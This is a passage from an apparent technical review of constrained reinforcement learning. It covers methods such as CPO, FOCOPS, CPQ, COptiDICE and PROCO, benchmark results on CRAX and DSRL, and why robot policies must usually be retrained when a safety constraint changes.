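$$C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

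The first condition requires the current policy's measured cost plus the predicted change in cost to stay within the budget. The prediction averages over the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take there. It is reliable only if the two policies are similar, so the second condition limits the average difference between their action probabilities, measured by KL divergence. The policies that meet this second condition form the *trust region*.

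If the delivery robot takes A one sixth of the time and B otherwise, it averages 3 grass steps. With a budget of 4, CPO lets it raise the share of A to at most one third. The robot can then stay at that mixture, because any further shift towards A would break the first condition.

In longer tasks the prediction can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

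where $\epsilon$ is the largest size, in any state, of the new policy's expected cost advantage over the old one. This guarantee is weak for typical values. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Even if $\epsilon$ is only 0.1, a policy with a budget of 25 could cost up to 165 without contradicting the theorem.

The practical algorithm also solves each update only approximately. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, point out that these approximations often produce updates that break the budget, and CPO then has to spend extra steps recovering. Their alternative, FOCOPS, first works out the best update as if the network could represent any policy:

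$$\pi^*(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)}{\tau}\Big)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how far the new policy moves from the old one. FOCOPS then trains the network to match $\pi^*$, skipping states where the network has already moved too far from the old policy. At a multiplier of 2/3, the exponent is the same for routes A and B, so the update preserves their ratio and makes route C less likely.

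CPO and FOCOPS both depend on the cost function through the cost critic. CPO uses the budget directly in the policy update and carries no multiplier from one round to the next. FOCOPS does carry a multiplier and updates it with essentially the same rule as PPO-Lagrangian, except that it can also cap the multiplier. The budget therefore affects the FOCOPS policy only through the multiplier.

### How the methods compare in CRAX

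*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven constrained methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated tasks. In some tasks, a robot must reach goals, push a block or circle a point while avoiding hazards. Others require a humanoid to run below a speed limit or crouch under a low ceiling, or a six-legged robot to walk with certain feet off the ground. Each task has three difficulty levels. Every method trained for 500 million steps, usually with ten different random seeds, with a cost budget of 25 per episode.

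CRAX runs both the simulation and the training on a graphics processor. It reached about 340,000 steps per second on one task and around a million on two others, which is 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used successor to Safety Gym. The full comparison took two weeks on a single processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate it would take nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium. On a simple arm-reaching task, one PPO run took 13 minutes. With a simulator this fast, retraining for a new constraint may take very little time.

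The table gives the results over all 24 combinations of task and difficulty. A method gets a "win" when it has the highest reward among the methods that stayed below the budget.

| Method | How it handles cost | Below budget | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | Subtracts cost from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | 96% | 2 |
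| PPO with PID | Adjusts a multiplier by PID control | 79% | 1 |
| Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when cost exceeds the budget | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Computes an ideal update, then imitates it | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Improves reward or reduces cost, depending on the current cost | 58% | 3 |

These percentages can mislead because they depend on a strict cost limit of 25. PPO with PID exceeded the limit in five of the 24 cases, but with average costs between 25.2 and 26.5. Some policies stayed below the limit by doing very little. At the easiest level of the humanoid speed task, FOCOPS had a cost of 3, but its reward was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian.

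The ranking also depends on settings unrelated to safety. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced how much PPO may change its policy in each update, the reward of three PPO-based methods in the block-pushing task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting all three ahead of FOCOPS.

They also ran PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15 and 35. Its cost followed the budget in every task, and tightening the budget by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it. This is what we would expect if the best reward is a concave function of the budget.

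Final results don't show how far a method exceeded its cost budget during training. For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues measured how far the cost exceeded the budget on average over all of training, as a fraction of the budget. In the easiest version of the humanoid speed task, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with PID and P3O all exceeded the budget during training but finished below it. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget of 25, yet its final policy had a cost of 19.3. FOCOPS stayed within the budget throughout but barely learned to run.

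PPO with PID overshot less than PPO-Lagrangian in every task where either went over the budget. This supports Stooke and colleagues' claim that PID control reduces violations during training, though the two methods ended with similar costs. In the block-pushing and circling tasks, all four methods overshot noticeably because the robot first had to discover which actions were unsafe.

### When the cost function prevents zero violations

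Some failures come from the cost function instead of the training algorithm. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) links the violations that remain under a zero budget to the form of the cost function. In Safety Gym, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both met a budget of 0.5, but neither met a budget of zero. The original cost was zero everywhere outside a hazard, so the robot received no warning signal as it approached one.

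He and colleagues first tried negative budgets, which no policy can meet when costs are never negative. CPO then optimized only for lower cost. With a budget of −1, it reached zero violations but lost much of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a budget of zero.

The robot then incurred a cost for every step that took it closer to the nearest hazard. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and still earned a good reward. CPO quickly reached zero violations, but its reward dropped. The same cost function can therefore suit one training method and not another.

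AutoCost automatically searches for a better cost function. It starts with 50 small neural networks that each calculate an extra cost from the robot's hazard sensors. It trains one policy with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian for each candidate, so each generation takes 100 training runs. It keeps the 10% of candidates with the fewest violations, changes them randomly and repeats. Once enough candidates reach zero violations, it selects those with the highest reward.

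The winning network adds a cost when the robot is just outside a hazard, which in effect creates a safety margin. A hand-tuned margin also eliminated violations but led to much less reward. With the network, the training constraint set a budget of zero for the original and extra costs combined. The policy never met that budget, but it did eliminate the actual violations, which the designer cared about.

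He and colleagues found this cost function in a task where a simple robot had to reach a goal among hazards. It also led to zero violations when the robot had to push a box, when solid pillars replaced the hazards and when a car replaced the robot, usually with some loss of reward. With a four-legged robot, it worked for PPO-Lagrangian, but CPO failed to learn the task with or without it. The researchers reused the cost function in all these settings but trained new policies for each one.

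## Training from a fixed dataset with cost labels

AutoCost and the other online methods let a robot run into hazards while it learns. If that is too dangerous or expensive, the designer can train offline from a log of earlier steps $(s,a,r,c,s')$. The records may come from several people or policies, some of them unsafe.

### Why wrong cost estimates go uncorrected

The critics learn much as they do online. The cost critic moves its estimate $Q_C(s,a)$ towards $c+\gamma Q_C(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the new policy would take in $s'$. If the log contains no example of $a'$ in a state like $s'$, $Q_C(s',a')$ is a guess. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the policy tends to favour actions whose value the critic has overestimated. An offline agent cannot discover the mistake by trying the action, as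 an online agent would.

Suppose the delivery robot's log covers routes A and C but not B, and the critics estimate B's reward correctly but its grass steps as 0 instead of 2. With a budget of 1, the robot would take A one time in eight and B otherwise. The predicted average would be 1 grass step, but the actual average would be 2.75.

Errors in estimated cost matter more than errors in estimated reward. As Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *COptiDICE*, reward estimates can be useful as long as they rank actions correctly, but the algorithm compares cost estimates directly with the budget. The robot still chooses the same policy if every route's estimated reward is 2 too high, but it can exceed its budget by 2 if every route's estimated cost is 2 too low.

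One remedy is to add a cost critic and a multiplier to an ordinary offline method that keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour. Xu and colleagues argue that staying close to that behaviour can conflict with staying within the cost budget. A policy that matches a partly unsafe log may exceed the budget, while deleting the unsafe runs also deletes many high-reward actions. Ideally, the policy would combine the safe parts of different runs.

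### CPQ: treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues' method, constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), handles an unfamiliar action as if it exceeded the budget. A separate neural network first learns which actions are typical of the log in each state, so that it can flag the others. Training then repeats three updates:

1. The cost critic learns from the records, while an extra term raises its estimates for flagged actions. The target for these estimates is 1.5 times the budget.
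2. The reward critic learns from the records, but counts future reward as zero if the next action's estimated cost is above the budget.
3. The policy moves towards the actions with the highest estimated reward, again counting an action as zero if its estimated cost is above the budget.

In symbols, the reward critic moves towards

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}(Q_C(s',a')\le d)\,Q(s',a')\big]$$

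where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Zero is a pessimistic value only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. For a robot that loses 0.01 per step, zero might look better than a long safe route.

CPQ also applies the budget to each action separately, which can lower the reward. With a grass budget of 4, it rejects route A because A uses 8 grass steps. The best remaining choice is to always take B, which earns 6, whereas the best mixture of A and B within the budget earns 7.33.

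The budget enters all three updates directly, so even the reward critic is tied to it more closely than in PPO-Lagrangian.

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated walking robots with a limit on motor torque. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy trained with CPO and half from an unsafe policy trained with PPO. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the baselines. It also worked when retrained on the same dataset for other limits. Xu and colleagues note that an online agent would have to collect new samples and learn from scratch after such a change.

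### COptiDICE: reweighting the records

Lee and colleagues start from the linear programme over occupancy measures. Their method, COptiDICE, gives each logged state and action a weight

$$w(s,a)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho_D(s,a)}$$

where $\rho_D$ is the share of the log that the state and action make up and $\rho$ is their share under the new policy. If the delivery robot's log contains routes A, B and C equally often, the best policy for a grass budget of 4 has weights of 1, 2 and 0. The weighted average of the logged costs is then $(1\times8+2\times2+0\times0)/3=4$, so the designer can estimate the new policy's cost without running it.

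COptiDICE also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the log, $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_D}[f(w)]$, where $f$ is a strictly convex function and $\beta$ sets the strength. Training adjusts four things together:

1. A network $\nu(s)$ learns a value for each state. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these values as Lagrange multipliers for the flow equations, which make sure the weights describe a possible policy.
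2. The weights follow from $\nu$ and the current cost multiplier $\lambda$. With the simple penalty $f(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, the weight is
$$w=\max\Big(0,\ 1+\frac{r-\lambda c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)}{\beta}\Big)$$
3. The algorithm estimates an upper bound on the new policy's cost and raises $\lambda$ if the bound is above the budget, or lowers it if the bound is below.
4. The policy learns to imitate the log, with each record counted in proportion to its weight.

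With $\beta=1$ and no upper bound, the delivery robot's weights become 1.08, 1.69 and 0.23. The policy still averages 4 grass steps and earns 7.21, slightly less than the optimal 7.33. But the strictly convex penalty breaks the tie that made a fixed multiplier unreliable in the original problem, so there is now only one best mixture at the right multiplier.

Reweighting the log cannot add behaviour that is missing from it. If the log never includes B, the best available policy takes A and C equally often and earns 6.50.

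The algorithm calculates the upper bound in step 3 by looking for small changes to the data distribution that make the estimated cost as high as possible, with a setting that limits the size of the changes. Lee and colleagues tested the bound on 10,000 small, randomly generated CMDPs with a cost budget of 0.1. When the logging policy had a cost of 0.11, COptiDICE generally met the budget, but none of the other methods did, including a version of COptiDICE without the upper bound. Estimating the dynamics from the log and solving the linear programme also produced policies that exceeded the budget, because the solution exploited poorly estimated transitions.

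### How much safety comes from staying close to the log

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, study a policy whose action probabilities stay close to those of the logging policy $\pi_b$ in every state. If the KL divergence is at most $\epsilon$ in both directions, their bound on the new policy's cost is

$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi_b)+\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma\,\epsilon_{\text{adv}})\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

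where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step and $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the logging policy over the new one in any state. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a guarantee that the new policy is at least as safe as the logged behaviour. The formula allows an extra cost, however, which can be very large. With $\gamma=0.99$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the extra term is over 1,400 even if $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is zero. No policy can have a discounted cost above 100 in that problem, so the bound provides no information.

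### The DSRL benchmark

Most recent papers on offline constrained methods test them on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with several online methods, including PID Lagrangian control, CPO and FOCOPS, under many different budgets. They recorded the runs and then removed many with nearly the same total reward and cost, to keep the data varied. The result is about 75,000 runs across 38 tasks:

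- 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which robots navigate among hazards or run under a speed limit.
- 8 Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot runs or circles.
- 9 MetaDrive tasks, in which a car drives on simulated roads.

DSRL reports reward on a scale where 0 is the lowest total recorded for the task and 1 is the highest. It divides cost by the budget, so a cost of 18 under a budget of 20 scores 0.9, and any score up to 1 counts as safe.

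In the original evaluation, Liu and colleagues trained each method separately for three budgets and averaged the scores. According to *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the budgets are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other tasks. Averaging can hide a violation. For example, a method that always has a cost of 25 in Safety-Gymnasium scores 1.25, 0.63 and 0.31. Its average of 0.73 counts as safe, although the method exceeds the budget of 20.

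### Recent results at a single budget

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on all 38 tasks with a budget of 10. The table shows how many tasks each of four single-budget methods kept within the budget, and its average reward in each group. BCQ-Lagrangian adds a cost multiplier to BCQ, an offline method that considers only actions similar to those in the log. BC-Safe imitates the logged runs that met the budget.

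| Method | Tasks within budget | Reward, Safety-Gymnasium | Reward, Bullet | Reward, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 37 of 38 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| CPQ | 27 of 38 | 0.24 | 0.39 | −0.05 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 15 of 38 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| COptiDICE | 14 of 38 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

BC-Safe, the simplest method, was by far the most reliable. CPQ's total includes all nine driving tasks, where its reward was below the lowest in the data. In some other tasks, its costs reached about 12 times the budget. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 and attributed it to errors in the cost critic. If the critic underestimates cost, the penalty has little effect, and if it overestimates it, the policy becomes too cautious.

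Hu and colleagues say they ran the baselines themselves, but their scores for CPQ, BCQ-Lagrangian and COptiDICE on all four button-pressing tasks are identical to the 2023 scores. The 2023 scores were averages over three looser budgets, so the matching scores are unlikely to be new results for a budget of 10. Hu and colleagues also chose each method's settings based on its results in the simulator, which a designer with only a log could not do.

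BC-Safe also benefits from how Liu and colleagues built DSRL. They trained policies under many budgets, so the data include good low-cost runs to imitate, whereas a log from a single careless operator might contain none.

### Reusing the log for a new constraint

If only the budget changes, the designer can retrain on the same records, provided they contain enough low-cost behaviour for the new budget. Hu and colleagues say that methods with a multiplier need full retraining for a new budget because the multiplier's updates depend on a fixed threshold. Their own method instead takes the budget as an input. With BC-Safe, the designer selects different runs for the new budget and trains the policy to imitate them.

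When the cost function changes, the designer may be able to calculate new labels for the existing data, which is called *relabelling*. If the log stores the robot's coordinates and the hazard zone moves to another corridor, a short program can check every stored position against the new zone, with no new driving. Relabelling also works for an added constraint, but each record then keeps its old cost and gains a second one.

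The policy still has to be trained again for a new constraint, because it has to imitate different records from the same log. In the log with equal numbers of A, B and C, COptiDICE's ideal weights for a grass budget of 4 were 1, 2 and 0. With a limit of 2 steps near people, the best policy always takes A, so the weights become 3, 0 and 0.

Relabelling fails when the cost depends on something the log does not store. A log of the robot's coordinates cannot show how close a pedestrian was or whether a passenger felt unsafe. If the robot also saved video, people could review it and add labels. Otherwise, the designer needs new data that includes the right sensor readings or human judgements.

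Even a perfectly labelled dataset may be inadequate, because the logged behaviour may have avoided the states that the new constraint penalises. If a robot never entered the new hazard corridor, relabelling gives every record a cost of zero. A cost critic trained on these records could predict zero everywhere, including inside the corridor.

### What a log with no incidents can prove

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trips under the same conditions, each with the same probability $p$ of an incident. The probability of seeing no incidents is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

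$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trips without an incident | 95% upper bound on the incident rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten trips without an incident are therefore compatible with an incident rate of one in four. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% requires 59 logged trips, all without an incident.

This bound applies only to the policy that produced the log. A newly trained policy may visit places the old one avoided, and the log has no data on the incident rate there, even if it records a million trips without an incident elsewhere.

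### Learning from few recorded violations

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies logs with few or no violations. Such a log may still contain states from which a violation is unavoidable. For example, an operator may stop a robot just before it hits a wall. The last recorded state is safe, but without the operator the robot's momentum would carry it into the wall.

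Their method, PROCO, replaces the missing violations with simulated ones:

1. A large language model reads a description of the task and the safety rule and writes a cost function. Its instructions are to make the function stricter than the rule, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe.
2. The algorithm tests the function on up to 100 recorded violations, all of which it must identify. It also checks that the function flags an acceptable share of the safe records. If either test fails, the language model gets feedback and tries again.
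3. Several neural networks learn the dynamics from the log.
4. The algorithm relabels the log with the new cost function. It also simulates short continuations from logged states, adding noise to the policy's actions, and keeps those that reach an unsafe state.
5. A critic learns from the logged and simulated data which states can no longer avoid a violation. An existing offline method then trains the policy on the original log, using this critic.

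Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, combining it with three existing offline methods. They removed all unsafe data except 100 samples per task, which they kept for checking the cost function. The table gives the number of tasks on which each method was safe and its average reward.

| Base method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Reward, alone | Reward, with PROCO |
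|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Safety improved greatly, but reward fell by half or more. The standard for "safe" was also looser than the stated requirement of zero violations, because Xue and colleagues divided costs by 10 and accepted any score up to 1.

Policies trained to imitate the safe-only data without PROCO were not safe on any task, although BC-Safe did well on DSRL. This is probably because BC-Safe imitates complete low-cost runs, while Xue and colleagues deliberately kept states that lead to violations. A policy that copies behaviour from those states can easily go on to violate the constraint.

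PROCO became less safe when Xue and colleagues left out the simulated continuations or did not relabel the log. Safety was also poor without the tests in step 2, so the results give little evidence about logs that contain no violations. Longer simulations reduced safety in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn. PROCO performed about equally well with OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but produced less safe policies with DeepSeek R1.

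Xue and colleagues did not test a change of constraint, but the steps suggest that a designer could reuse the learned dynamics, because they do not depend on the cost function. The language model would have to write a new cost function, and the designer would have to retrain both the critic and the policy.

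## Why a trained policy does not carry over to a new constraint

When the constraint changes, the designer usually trains the policy again, whether from live experience or from a log. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The best policy depends on the constraint.
2. The trained networks lack the information needed to work out the new best policy.
3. The agent has little experience of places that were costly under the old constraint and are attractive under the new one.
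4. The evidence that the policy is safe applies only to the old cost and budget.

If all four premises hold, the designer cannot rely on the old policy, and the general remedy is to train again. But each premise has exceptions, and even together they do not imply that training must start from scratch.

### When the best policy stays the same

The delivery robot had a different best policy under each of four constraints, so changing the constraint can change which policy is best. Lee, Heo and colleagues point out in *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning* that designers generally don't know in advance which budget gives the level of safety they want. If the trained policy is dangerous or too cautious, they have to retrain it with another budget.

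Some changes to the constraint leave the best policy the same. For example, doubling every cost and the budget only changes the units, so the same policies remain feasible and the Lagrange multiplier halves.

Tightening a budget or adding a constraint can only remove policies from the feasible set. If the old best policy is still in the set, it is still the best, because it was already at least as good as the others. For example, the delivery robot's best policy under a grass budget of 4 averages 4 steps near people. It remains the best policy if we add a budget of 5 for those steps, but a budget of 2 would rule it out, and the robot would need a different policy.

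A looser budget makes no difference if the old one did not restrict the robot. If it did, the multiplier limits how much reward the old policy can be missing. The best reward $R(d)$ is a concave function of the budget, so raising the budget from $d$ to $d'$ gives

$$R(d')\le R(d)+\lambda\,(d'-d)$$

With a grass budget of 1, the delivery robot's multiplier is 1.5. Raising the budget to 4 can therefore add at most 4.5 to the reward, and it actually adds 2.83. A designer could use this upper bound to decide whether retraining is worthwhile, although the multiplier at the end of a real training run may differ noticeably from the correct value.

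### What the critics leave out

Suppose the robot trains with a single cost that adds 1 for each step on grass and 1 for each step near people. At some junction, the cost critic predicts 3 for turning left, which leads to three steps on grass, and 3 for turning right, which leads to three steps near people. If a new constraint counts only steps near people, the correct values are 0 for left and 3 for right, but they can't be recovered from the old predictions, which are both 3.

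The critic's value is a weighted sum of how often the policy will take each action in each state, with the old costs as weights. In a grid of 100 cells with four moves, this sum reduces 400 counts to one number. Infinitely many sets of counts give the same total, but their totals can differ greatly under a new constraint's costs.

Comparing the critic's values in neighbouring states recovers only the old cost function, which the designer already had. If the value is 3 before a step and 2 after it, then the step's cost was 1, ignoring discounting. The designer still cannot tell from this whether the step was on grass or near people.

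The policy network contains even less information about the alternatives. If it always takes route A, its probabilities for B and C are both close to zero, and they don't show which would be the better replacement if a new constraint rules out A.

Some methods combine reward and cost. Girstl and colleagues built a baseline in which one network learns the value of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. They note that a large change in the multiplier $\lambda$ alone forces the whole network to adapt, which is slow. With separate critics, the multiplier can change freely, but they write that a change in the costs or rewards still requires "complete retraining" of both. The cost critic has to learn the new costs, and the reward critic has to adjust as the policy changes.

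For some new constraints, the old policy lacks a necessary input. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) study rules about the order of events, such as waiting until a traffic sign turns green. A similar rule might require the delivery robot to stay out of the courtyard once it has crossed the lawn. The robot's position does not show whether it has crossed the lawn, so a policy network that receives only the position cannot follow the rule reliably, whatever its weights. Cho and colleagues' approach would add a record of the rule's progress to the state.

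### Evaluating the old policy without new training

The designer is better off if the robot trained with separate critics for grass and people, both for the same policy. Suppose the new cost is a weighted sum of the two old ones, $c'=w_g c_g+w_p c_p$. Expected totals are linear in the costs, so

$$Q_{c'}^\pi(s,a)=w_g\,Q_g^\pi(s,a)+w_p\,Q_p^\pi(s,a)$$

If a step near people now counts five times as much as a step on grass, the left turn at the junction has a cost of 3 and the right turn has a cost of 15. The designer can immediately calculate the old policy's new cost from any state, but only as accurately as the critics' estimates.

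This is not enough to find the new best policy. Suppose the robot can either take a detour with 2 steps near people or go straight on to a second junction. There, the old policy turns left through a courtyard, with 6 steps near people, so the critic predicts 2 for the detour and 6 for going straight. A robot that picks the lower number takes the detour, although going straight and then turning right would avoid people completely.

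The value of 6 was correct for the old policy. Once the robot changes its choice at the second junction, the critic has to learn the values of the new policy before the robot can choose correctly at the first junction. Training repeats these two steps, changing the policy and then relearning its values.

### Places the old policy avoided

Suppose the hazard zone has moved out of a 12-step corridor, which is now the best route to the goal. The trained robot enters the corridor by chance on one trip in a hundred and turns back half the time after each step inside, so it reaches the far end about five times in a million trips. Its critics have almost no recent data from the corridor, so their predictions there depend mostly on how the networks happen to generalise.

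The robot probably drove through the corridor early in training, because a Lagrangian method usually starts with a multiplier of zero. But PPO-Lagrangian discards each batch of episodes after one round of updates. Other methods store past steps in a *replay buffer*, which usually keeps only the most recent ones. Girstl and colleagues trained their main agent for 500,000 steps and applied no penalty during the first 100,000. Its buffer held only 25,000 steps, so the unpenalised ones were gone long before training ended.

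Girstl and colleagues also tested an extreme change in which the forbidden and permitted areas of the floor plan swapped places, apart from small connections to the start and the goal. For some agents, they had first used random observations from the floor plan to train the part of the network that represents states. When they then trained all the networks further on the new costs, these agents tended to improve, while agents without this preparation sometimes got worse. They suspect that the unprepared agents lacked a useful representation of the areas they used to avoid. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and they judged the results mainly by looking at the robots' paths.

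Lack of experience is less of a problem for some tighter budgets than for others. With a grass budget of 4, the delivery robot regularly takes routes A and B. A budget of 3 requires only a different mixture of those two routes, but a budget of 1 requires route C, which the robot may not have taken since early in training.

### Test results under the old cost

Suppose the delivery robot averages 4 grass steps over 100 test deliveries. Because it mixes routes A and B, the count varies between deliveries, and the 95% upper bound on its true average is about 4.5. The test therefore supports a budget of 5 but not one of 4.2, although the measured average is below both. The designer can reuse the results for a new budget, but may need more deliveries if that budget is close to the measured average.

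The old totals are of little use for a new cost function, so the designer has to relabel detailed records of the deliveries or run new tests.

A policy trained under one cost function may not carry over to another, even if both rank runs in the same order. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) show why in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, which studies a related setting where the algorithm learns a cost function from human judgements. People compare pairs of runs and label each run as safe or unsafe. The standard statistical model for such comparisons learns the order of the runs but can badly misestimate how much their costs differ.

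For example, suppose nine out of ten runs cost 2, the tenth costs 60, and the budget for the average cost is 5. The true average is 7.8. A learned cost function that assigns 2 to each of the nine runs and 8 to the tenth ranks them correctly and puts each on the correct side of 5. But its average is only 2.6, so the policy appears to meet the budget when it actually exceeds it.

Li and colleagues argue that real safety costs often have this shape, because a robot that has collided with one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble. Their method raises the estimated costs of unsafe runs further above the threshold, so the learned average is less likely to be too low.

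### When the old policy still meets the budget

In one case the designer can know without any new data that the old policy $\pi$ is still feasible. If the new cost is nowhere higher than the old one and the new budget $d'$ is no lower than $d$, then the policy's new expected cost $C'(\pi)$ satisfies

$$C'(\pi)\le C(\pi)\le d\le d'$$

This holds, for instance, when a hazard zone shrinks and the budget stays the same. The old policy may no longer be the best, because it still avoids cells that are no longer hazardous. The condition only has to hold for the states the policy reaches and the actions it takes there. A new hazard in a building the robot never enters does not affect the policy's cost.

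If the new cost is higher in some places, the size of the difference limits how far the total can move:

$$|C'(\pi)-C(\pi)|=\left|\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c'(s_t,a_t)-c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\right|\le\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\max_{s,a}|c'-c|=\frac{\max_{s,a}|c'-c|}{1-\gamma}$$

The inequality replaces the difference at every step by the largest difference anywhere, and the remaining sum of discounts is $1/(1-\gamma)$.

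This bound is very weak. With $\gamma=0.99$, a difference of 0.1 per step allows the discounted cost to change by 10, which is twice a budget of 5. To guarantee a change of at most 1, the two cost functions must agree to within 0.01 everywhere. If a hazard zone with a cost of 1 per step moves, the largest difference is 1 and the bound is 100, which is the highest discounted cost any policy can have.

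The bound is weak because it allows for a policy that spends all its time where the costs differ most. The occupancy measure gives a better one:

$$C'(\pi)-C(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\max\big(0,\ c'(s,a)-c(s,a)\big)$$

If the robot spends 2% of its discounted time in the new hazard zone, its cost can rise by at most 2. To use this bound, the designer has to know where the policy spends its time, so a record of cost totals is not enough.

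Either bound helps only if the old policy uses less than its full budget, and a well-trained policy often uses all of it. The best policy uses the whole budget whenever a larger one would allow more reward. The delivery robot's best policy for a grass budget of 4 therefore exceeds a budget of 3.9. A designer who expects the constraint to change could train for a budget of 3 from the beginning, but at a multiplier of 2/3, this would reduce reward by two thirds of a unit per delivery.

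### Inferring a constraint and training a new policy for it

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning gives some evidence of what researchers reuse in practice. It infers an unknown cost function from demonstrations by an expert who respects the constraint. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The shorter one is the faster way to the goal, but a lion is standing on it, so the expert takes the longer one. The reward does not explain this choice, so a learner that knows nothing about lions can still infer that it should avoid the shorter bridge.

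The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, a policy learns to maximise the known reward under the current estimate of the cost. A second network then raises the cost of states and actions that this policy uses more than the expert does. An additional term in the second step favours cost functions that forbid as few states and actions as possible.

In the main transfer experiment, the demonstrations came from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 113 state variables and 8 action variables. Ant earns reward for moving away from its starting point and finds it easier to go backwards, but the hidden constraint forbade every position with $x<-3$. Anwar and colleagues transferred the inferred cost function to two other robots:

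- An Ant with two of its legs disabled.
- A simple Point robot, which earns reward for moving anticlockwise in a circle at a distance of 10 units from its starting point.

Point has none of Ant's joints, so for this transfer they inferred the cost function again using only Ant's $x$ and $y$ coordinates. They then trained a new policy for each robot with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

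Both robots reached the level of an expert. Anwar and colleagues also transferred cost functions from two simpler inference methods. The resulting policies never broke the constraint, but they earned less reward than a robot that ignored it, even though every test run ended at the first violation. These cost functions were probably too restrictive. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues repeated both transfers with ten seeds and a different inference method. They also trained new policies on the transferred cost functions, and did slightly better than Anwar and colleagues' method.

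Other researchers change the task as well. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, recorded 32 demonstrations of a simulated tray carrying an object without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. They then trained a policy on the cost inferred from these demonstrations and a reward for the new task. They tested the tray task in 6,000 environments with three types of object, and half of the environments had random start and goal positions. Across this and two other tasks, they report success rates in new situations up to 72% higher than the next best method's.

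A cost function inferred from demonstrations does not always transfer safely to a different robot. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that methods for inferring constraints recover the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid a failure, rather than the failure itself. For example, a heavy robot cannot stop quickly, so its demonstrations never show it moving fast near a wall. The constraint inferred from them would be stricter than a lighter robot needs. If the constraint came from the lighter robot instead, it could allow the heavy one to move too fast to avoid the wall.

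All these experiments keep the constraint and change the robot, the task or the surroundings, whereas a designer with a new constraint keeps the robot and the task. Point could not have used Ant's policy, because the two robots have different controls. The experiments therefore show that researchers reuse the cost function and retrain the policy, but not whether retraining was necessary.

### Unsafe, suboptimal, or in need of a fresh start

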